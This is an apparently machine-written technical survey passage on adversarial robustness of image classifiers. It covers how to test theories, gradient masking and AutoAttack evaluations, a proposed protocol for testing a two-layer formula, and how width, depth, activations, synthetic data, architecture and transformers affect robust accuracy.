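The weakest test is a simulation that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The theorem already guarantees the outcome, so agreement shows only that the proof has no major error and that its unstated constants are not very large. A simulation is more informative when it violates one of the assumptions. Lee and Chung's simulation violated their theorem's dimension condition and still matched its prediction, which suggests that the result holds without the condition, even though the proof needs it.

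A second design relaxes the assumptions one at a time. For a frozen-gate theory, this means letting the gates respond to the attack, then training the output layer too, then replacing a single gradient step with a strong multi-step attack. If the error rises sharply after one of these changes, the theory depends on that assumption. But the design can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. When Cheng and colleagues compared forced and free gates on sixteen networks, their attacks were probably weak in both conditions, so the comparison could not show how much harm free gates do under a strong attack.

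Repeating a measurement on deeper networks can show whether errors accumulate with depth, but this requires several networks at each depth. Cheng and colleagues trained only one fully connected network at each depth. With free gates, the error of their update formula rose tenfold from two layers to four, then fell at five. Either depth or the random seed could have caused these changes.

Correlations across images or models take little compute because they need no retraining, but a third factor can produce them. Chance can also produce them when there are few models. Lee and Chung's first comparison of teachers ranks four, and a random ranking of four would match the predicted order one time in 24.

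A better test is to intervene on the supposed cause, as researchers do in toy networks when they change the sparsity of the features or the width of the hidden layer, but in deep networks an intervention usually changes several things at once. At least three interventions have prevented catastrophic overfitting in some settings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised non-linearity, Lin suppressed adversarial examples that fail to mislead the classifier, and Pan reset the weights to their running average. Each paper gave a different cause for the overfitting. All three explanations could be right if they describe successive steps in one process, but the success of the interventions doesn't show which step comes first.

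The strongest test is to predict an outcome that was not used to build the theory, ideally in writing before anyone measures it. Lee and Chung came close with their shuffled-label test, whose result would be surprising unless the networks were memorising the unlearnable images as noise.

### Trends that many theories predict

Early stopping improves robust test accuracy, and there are at least four theoretical explanations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training eventually fits a shrinking set of unconfident examples. Fu and Wang argue that adversarial training in very wide networks converges to the result of ordinary training. Lee and Chung attribute the late drop in robust accuracy to memorised noise. Zhang, Wang and Arora prove a bound on the gap between training and test performance, and this bound loosens as training continues. Another plot of the late drop would fit all four explanations,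 so it would not favour any of them.

A useful experiment is one for which the theories predict different results. If Fu and Wang are right, very long adversarial training should reduce robust accuracy to that of an ordinary network, which is close to zero. If Lee and Chung are right, most of this drop should disappear when the unlearnable images are left out of the training set.

### Gradient masking

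Many tests measure robust accuracy, which a weak attack overestimates. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the gradient at an input does not point towards nearby adversarial examples, for example because it is zero or too noisy to follow.

The scale of a network's output alone can cause masking. Suppose a network with a sigmoid output classifies an example of class +1 with a margin of 2, so the slope of its loss is 0.12. Multiplying the output by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the margin to 20. Single-precision arithmetic then rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the slope becomes exactly 0, and PGD cannot move. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in small networks trained to read ballots, which often gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1.

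Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much the choice of attack can affect measured robustness. One published CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under a gradient attack on its cross-entropy loss, and about 41% under attacks that did not depend on the scale of the output.

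Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the gap between class scores by another gap between them, so rescaling the output has no effect.
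- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. One MNIST model fell from a reported 64% to 0%. Adversarially trained models mostly lost little robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

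Gradient masking also occurs in ordinary adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in the random seed. One had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, far lower than PGD did. When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably masked. This happened in seven of ten runs with the same settings.

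A theory that someone checks only against PGD accuracy may therefore seem to predict robustness when it really predicts masking.

### A case in which AutoAttack was too weak

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) proposed a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, computed on randomly altered copies of the image at several resolutions. The paper reported high robustness under AutoAttack without adversarial training. It also showed that attacks on the defence produced images resembling the target class, which people often take as a sign of robustness.

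In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the defense with the published code and built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
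| The same, with gradients averaged over the random alterations | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% |

The main obstacle to the attack was the defence's rule for combining predictions, which hid the gradient. Replacing the rule with an average gave the attack a usable gradient, and the resulting perturbations still fooled the original network.

A simple check would have exposed the problem. It replaces the network's last layer with one for which every input is known to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of these examples. *Keep It Real* (2025) used another check, replacing a defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well with the noise, which suggests that the real gradient contained little useful information.

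Errors can also make an attack too strong. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. They now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate script.

### Why MNIST results may not transfer

On MNIST, gradient attacks are often not the strongest. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the most effective single attack on MNIST models, but the rescaled-loss attack was usually the most effective on CIFAR-10. For the networks of Mądry and colleagues, the best gradient-based attack left 90.6% accuracy on MNIST and Square Attack left 88.6%. On CIFAR-10, the best gradient-based attack left 44.3% and Square Attack left 53.1%.

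The likely reason is that most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. A network that thresholds each pixel at 0.5 can undo any change of up to 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, and a threshold has no useful gradient. CIFAR-10 pixels take many intermediate values, so thresholding doesn't work there. A formula for gradient attacks, such as the one Cheng and colleagues tested only on MNIST, can therefore be accurate on MNIST without describing the worst perturbation.

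### When a small relative error means little

A formula can have a low relative error and still miss an effect entirely if that effect is small compared with the other terms. Suppose an ordinary weight update changes some quantity by 10.0, and the attack adds 0.3. A formula that leaves out the attack predicts 10.0 when the measured value is 10.3, a relative error of only 2.9%.

The free-gate tests by Cheng and colleagues have a similar problem. If their attacks were as weak as the forced-gate errors suggest (A of about 0.01), a formula with no exponential growth would have predicted perturbations only 0.5% shorter. That difference is smaller than the 2.4% error from free gates in the two-layer network, so these tests could not show whether there was exponential growth.

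Relative error becomes very large when the measured value is close to zero, so Cheng and colleagues dropped the worst 10% of examples. It is better to compare the formula's total error with that of a simple baseline, such as a formula that ignores the attack, because this keeps every example and shows whether the theory predicts better than the baseline.

### A protocol for testing a two-layer formula

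The following test avoids most of these problems and needs only modest computing power. It concerns fully connected ReLU networks with a sigmoid output and no biases. For an image x, let M be the margin, g̃ the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and g̃ₕ its gradient with respect to the inputs of the first hidden layer. If the gates stay as they are at x, the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin to

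M′ = M − ε‖g̃‖₁

A gradient step of size η on the first layer's weights, using the attacked image, then changes g̃ by Δg̃, and

Q = g̃·Δg̃ / (η‖g̃ₕ‖²) = M′ / (1 + e^(M′))

This is the exact two-layer result from the analysis of frozen gates, divided by η‖g̃ₕ‖² so that images are comparable. If it holds, all images lie on one curve, with Q = 0.27 at M′ = 1 and Q = −0.73 at M′ = −1. Q changes sign once the attack succeeds, which distinguishes this prediction from the common claim that adversarial training simply shrinks input gradients.

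With fixed gates, g̃ is linear in the first layer's weights regardless of how many layers follow. The formula is therefore exact at any depth and can fail only if gates flip.

1. Train networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to separate the birds from the ships in CIFAR-10. Use five random seeds per depth, and train each network once in the ordinary way and once against ten-step PGD at 8/255.
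2. For each of the 2,000 test images, compute M, g̃ and g̃ₕ at the clean image and save the predicted Q for budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A range of budgets should give both signs of M′. (If pixels must stay in their legal range, clip the perturbation before computing M′.)
3. With the gates forced to their state at x, apply the attack and the weight step, and measure Q. Make the step so small that it would not flip any gate at x.
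4. Repeat with free gates and a strong attack. Run PGD for 100 steps from ten random starts, lowering the margin itself instead of raising the cross-entropy loss, so that a saturated loss cannot hide the gradient. Run Square Attack as well, and keep the perturbation with the lowest margin. Standard AutoAttack does not fit here because its rescaled loss needs at least four classes.
5. Use a separate script to check that every perturbation is within the budget.

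The baseline ignores the attack and predicts M / (1 + e^M). The score E is the formula's total absolute error over all images, divided by the baseline's. E is 0 if the formula is exact and 1 if it is no more accurate than the baseline. For a single image with M = 2, M′ = −1 and a measured Q of −0.60, the formula is off by 0.13 and the baseline by 0.84, a ratio of 0.15.

The tolerance should be fixed before the measurements. A reasonable choice is to require a median E of at most 0.2 across seeds at every budget, and the correct sign of Q on at least 90% of the images where the predicted M′ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The second rule excludes images based on the prediction, never on the error.

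| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Forced gates, E above 0.001 | The code has a bug, and the run gives no evidence about the theory |
| Free gates, one hidden layer, E above 0.2 | The formula fails even in the two-layer networks that it describes |
| E below 0.2 with one hidden layer but above it with four or eight | The formula does not carry over to those depths |
| Wrong sign on more than 10% of the selected images | The prediction that the effect reverses when an attack succeeds is wrong, whatever the value of E |
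| E below 0.2 only in adversarially trained networks | The formula may describe late adversarial training but not its start |
| E below 0.2 and correct signs in every network | The formula holds for single first-layer updates in networks of this kind |

The fifth result seems the most likely. Roth and colleagues found that deep networks are close to linear within the training budget after adversarial training, but not after ordinary training.

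If the formula passes the test, each later version of the experiment should relax one more assumption. The first could train all the layers at once, which adds terms that the formula leaves out. Convolutional layers would need a new derivation because they use the same weights at many positions. A ten-class version would test whether the runner-up class stays the same during an attack, which the two-class task cannot do.

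## Effects of depth, width, architecture and data that shallow models leave out

Even a formula that passed this test would describe only a single weight update. A deep network's final robust accuracy also depends on its width, depth, activation function, architecture and amount of training data. Two-layer models leave out some of these factors and fix others by assumption.

### Width

Several results for shallow networks imply that robust networks need more parameters, including Gao and colleagues' capacity bound and the "law of robustness". As More, Das and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Does Order Matter*, the law is that fitting the training data with a smooth function takes many more parameters than fitting it with a function that need not be smooth. In the random-features model, however, a very large number of neurons can increase robust test error.

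The experiments show that width helps only if the training objective changes with it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10. The widening factor multiplies the number of channels, so a factor of 10 gives about 100 times as many weights as a factor of 1.

An example counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues measured these two conditions separately and called the share of examples that meet the second "perturbation stability". They trained with TRADES and varied λ, the weight of its penalty on output changes under attack. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

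| Widening factor | Clean, λ = 6 | Stable, λ = 6 | Robust, λ = 6 | Best λ | Clean, best λ | Stable, best λ | Robust, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

Doubling the width from 5 to 10 did not help at λ = 6, the value most people used, as clean accuracy rose slightly but stability fell. The wider network did better when λ was tuned for each width. The stable share at the best λ was almost exactly 72% at all three widths, so the whole gain from width came from clean accuracy. This pattern may be specific to TRADES. In standard adversarial training with an adjustable λ, the stable share at the best setting fell from 70.3% to 65.7% as the width grew, although the best λ for the widest network was also the largest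 tested.

Tuning λ on a large network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues tuned it on a very thin one, recorded the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and adjusted λ on the wide network to keep that ratio. For the widest network, this took 50 GPU hours instead of 192 and gave the same robust accuracy (56.5%). Their network also did better under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reaching 54.7% compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

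They also found that the late drop in robust test accuracy comes mainly from falling stability. This fits Lee and Chung's observation that networks still correctly classify most of the newly vulnerable images when the images are not attacked.

Theory for shallow models correctly predicts the direction of the width effect but not its size. A capacity bound of order nd does not determine how many points of robust accuracy a wider network gains, and none of the bounds predicts that the best λ triples between a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10.

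Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to lazy training. For a network of width m with H layers whose weights stay close to their random initial values, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH). Their measurements show the same trend, with wider WideResNets having larger input gradients throughout adversarial training. But an upper bound that grows with width does not show that the gradient itself grows, and a later bound grows much less with width.

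### Depth and initialisation

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, separate the effects of width, depth and the scale of the initial weights. They use the gradient at the clean input to measure the average change in a network's output when the input moves by up to ε in a random direction. They also call this "perturbation stability", but here a larger value means a less stable network, so "average sensitivity" is a clearer name.

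For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers, width m, d inputs and o outputs, they prove that the average sensitivity divided by ε is at most of order

(√(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)) × γ^(L−2)

The factor γ depends on how the weights are initialised. ReLU removes about half of a signal's squared length at each layer. He initialisation uses weights with variance 2/m to make up for this, so γ = 1. LeCun initialisation uses variance 1/m, so the signal shrinks at every layer and γ = 0.71. For a ten-layer network, the bound is then 16 times lower with LeCun initialisation than with He initialisation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps robustness under LeCun initialisation and hurts it under He initialisation.

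The benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation is at least partly an effect of scale. In a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the gradient times the input. Weights that make the gradient 16 times smaller also make the output 16 times smaller, so an attacker needs the same perturbation to flip the prediction. The measure does not divide by the size of the output, so a network with smaller outputs gets a better score. Zhu and colleagues note that, in practice, deep networks whose signals shrink at initialisation are hard to train.

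Under He initialisation, the harm from depth also has a limit. The first term in the bracket rises with width until m = L³/2 and then dies away exponentially. For ten layers, the peak is at 500 neurons, and by 10,000 neurons the bound hardly depends on depth or width. The improvement over earlier theory is large. With ten layers, 10,000 neurons, ten outputs, every constant set to 1 and a third common initialisation, a 2021 bound by Huang and colleagues gives about 580,000, the bound of Wu and colleagues gives about 7,000, and this one gives about 1. (Strictly, the bound of Wu and colleagues applies to ten layers only at widths above 10¹².)

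The experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer. At every depth, sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. It rose with depth under He initialisation and fell with depth under LeCun initialisation. The bound predicts these trends but not the width at which sensitivity peaks. For two layers, with constants of 1, it predicts a peak at 4 neurons, so sensitivity should have fallen across all the widths tested, but it rose at first.

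Average sensitivity is also a weak guide to adversarial robustness. If a score has gradient g, the worst perturbation of length ε changes it by ε‖g‖, while a random one typically changes it by ε‖g‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. On MNIST the worst case is 28 times larger. Two networks could also have the same average sensitivity but differ greatly in how sharply their gradients change near an input, which matters for a multi-step attack. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks without adversarial training, so their experiments do not show what effect depth has after it.

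The best evidence here on the effect of network size comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks published defences by robust accuracy, using the AutoAttack result or a lower figure if another attack has found one. Some papers have entries for several network sizes. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for two papers from 2021. One added a million synthetic images to the training data, and the other added 100 million. In the names of the WideResNets (WRN), the first number is the depth and the second is the widening factor.

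| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.7% | 58.6% |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| WRN-106-16 | 64.6% | no entry |

Going from 70 layers to 106 at the same width added 0.4 points. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added about 3 points, but this changed both depth and width. Extra depth alone seems to help very little at these sizes.

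A two-layer model has a fixed depth, so it does not predict the direction or size of the effects of depth. The frozen-gate formula for a first-layer update applies at any depth, but it does not show which depth gives the most robust trained network.

### Smooth activations

Most of the theory in the earlier sections is about ReLU. Many recent robust networks instead use SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which multiplies the input z by a sigmoid, replacing ReLU's on/off gate with a gradual one. These networks have no activation patterns in the strict sense, so methods that count linear regions or list patterns do not apply to them.

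The two-neuron network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), shows how a smooth activation could help adversarial training by letting the attack find better training examples. At x = (0.3, −0.05) with a budget of 0.1, FGSM missed the worst case because the second neuron was off. With SiLU in place of ReLU, that neuron has a slope of 0.475 at x, so FGSM raises x₂ as well as lowering x₁. It finds the true worst case in one step, which lowers the score from 0.197 to 0.084.

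SiLU's advantage over ReLU depends on the scale of the hidden weights, however. If they are 100 times larger, the second neuron's input is −5, where SiLU slopes slightly downwards. FGSM then moves x₂ the wrong way and stops at a score of about 20, although 15 is possible. This is the same failure as with ReLU. So the shallow model predicts that smooth activations help when an attack moves neurons by amounts similar to the width of the smooth region. It does not predict how many points they add.

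The leaderboard gives only a rough idea of the size of this effect, because none of the entries below, which date from 2021 to 2023, isolates the switch from ReLU to a smooth function. A WRN-28-10 with a trainable variant of SiLU (PSSiLU), trained with about 6 million synthetic images, has an accuracy of 61.6%. Three ordinary WRN-28-10 networks trained with a million synthetic images have accuracies between 60.8% and 61.0%, and one trained with 10 million has 63.9%. Any gain from the trainable activation is therefore smaller than the differences caused by data and training methods.

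### Data and compute

The amount of training data has had a much larger effect. In 2020, one group's best WRN-70-16 reached 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data. In 2023, a network of the same shape reached 70.7% with 50 million synthetic images from a better generator. Training methods also improved in those three years, so the gain may not be due entirely to the data.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the trade-off between model size and data more carefully. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using TRADES with a ten-step attack. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero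 for a perfect generator. They trained each network on almost every image only once.

They fitted the loss under attack with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. E is the part of the loss that neither a larger network nor more data can remove. B and E depend on the quality of the images.

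With good synthetic data, the most efficient way to use more compute is to increase the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate. With 100 times more compute, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. With the worst images, the best split was a network about 29 times larger and a dataset about 3.5 times larger, because extra poor-quality images add little.

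Earlier networks used compute inefficiently. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% robust accuracy. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. Their best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

Shallow models predict the direction of the data effect. In the models of Li and Li and of Lee and Chung, robust overfitting comes from fitting the noise in individual examples, which takes many passes over the same data. A network trained on each image only once has little chance to fit this noise. Sabelli's single-neuron analysis resembles this one-pass regime because it uses a fresh example at every step. But none of these models gives the exponents α and β, and none has a term for the quality of synthetic images,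 because their training and test data come from the same distribution.

### The predicted ceiling

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset become. Even with perfect synthetic data, reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the record network needed.

An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude calls for caution, and Bartoldson and colleagues' own fits are inconsistent about how low the loss can go. For one of the generators, a simpler fit without the constant E predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, whereas their main fit puts the minimum loss on the same data at 0.56.

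The team also looked for a cause outside the formula. Three members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. If people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original class or drawn a different one. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

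Three team members are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network instead of the people, so human accuracy under a targeted attack could be lower. The result is still a problem for much of the shallow theory, because many proofs assume that the classes are more than 2ε apart or that a robust feature survives every allowed perturbation. At 8/255 this seems to be false for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. Early results suggest that training attacks also create invalid images, so some of Lee and Chung's unlearnable training images may be invalid.

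A very simple model can produce a ceiling on robust accuracy. If each class is a Gaussian cluster whose centre lies 2.33 standard deviations from the decision boundary, the best classifier gets 99% of clean examples right and 90% under an ℓ2 attack of 1.05 standard deviations, even with unlimited data. But the distance and the attack size were chosen to give these accuracies, and there is no independent way to measure them from real images.

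### The leaderboard in 2026

In a copy of RobustBench from 2 April 2026, the WRN-94-16 from 2024 was still first on CIFAR-10, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top entry on CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 from 2023, had 42.7%.

The CIFAR-10 entry in second place is another case in which AutoAttack was too weak. It adds a step that sparsifies the activations of the leading network, and it scored 75.3% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack, which replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowered the score to 73.1%, below that of the original network. An entry that builds a differential equation into a WRN-70-16 dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% when the attack used perturbations made for the network it was based on.

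### Architecture

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, measured how much a network's layout matters. They used a standard family of small convolutional networks built from a repeated cell, whose six connections can each be one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution or a skip connection. They trained all 6,466 distinct networks against seven-step PGD at 8/255, on three datasets with three random seeds each, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

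On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40% to 70%. In the ten most robust networks, nearly all connections were 3×3 convolutions, apart from one that was usually a skip connection. The most robust network reached 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

After adversarial training, the rank correlation between the networks' clean accuracy and PGD accuracy was 0.985, where 1 means that both measures put the networks in the same order. Choosing a network for its clean accuracy thus comes close to choosing the most robust one. But the rank correlation between PGD accuracy after ordinary training and PGD accuracy after adversarial training was only 0.38. A theory tested on ordinarily trained networks, such as Zhu and colleagues' account of depth, may therefore rank architectures wrongly for adversarial training.

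In large networks, the design seems to matter less than the data. On RobustBench, a WRN-70-16 with a modified design reaches 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the standard design, with both trained using 50 million synthetic images. Two-layer fully connected models have no cells, convolutions or skip connections, so they predict neither effect.

### Transformers and language models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and combine them through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. The transformers on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are XCiT models from 2022, with robust accuracy rising from 56.1% for the small version to 57.6% for the large one. WRN-28-10, a convolutional network from 2020 that also trained with extra data, has higher robust accuracy (62.8%) but lower clean accuracy (89.5%, compared with 91.7% for the large XCiT). This comparison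 is old, and on ImageNet the two families are close, with 59.6% robust accuracy for the Swin-L transformer and 58.5% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-L.

Fixing the gates does not make a transformer linear in its input, because the attention weights also change under attack and multiply the quantities they average. A formula like that of Cheng and colleagues would also have to hold the attention weights fixed, and the shallow ReLU models give no estimate of the resulting error.

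Language models take discrete tokens as input, so they have no equivalent of changing every pixel by 8/255. Some defences instead perturb a hidden layer's activations during training, up to a maximum length ε. If the layers above responded linearly, the worst change in a score would again be ε times the length of its gradient, taken with respect to those activations. But ε has no fixed meaning there. In a model without normalisation layers, doubling one layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves every output unchanged, yet the same attack then needs an ε twice as large. A perturbed activation also need not correspond to any text a user could type. Two-layer theory can supply the form of the attack but not ε, and so it predicts neither the direction nor the size of the change that such training causes in the model's responses to real prompts.
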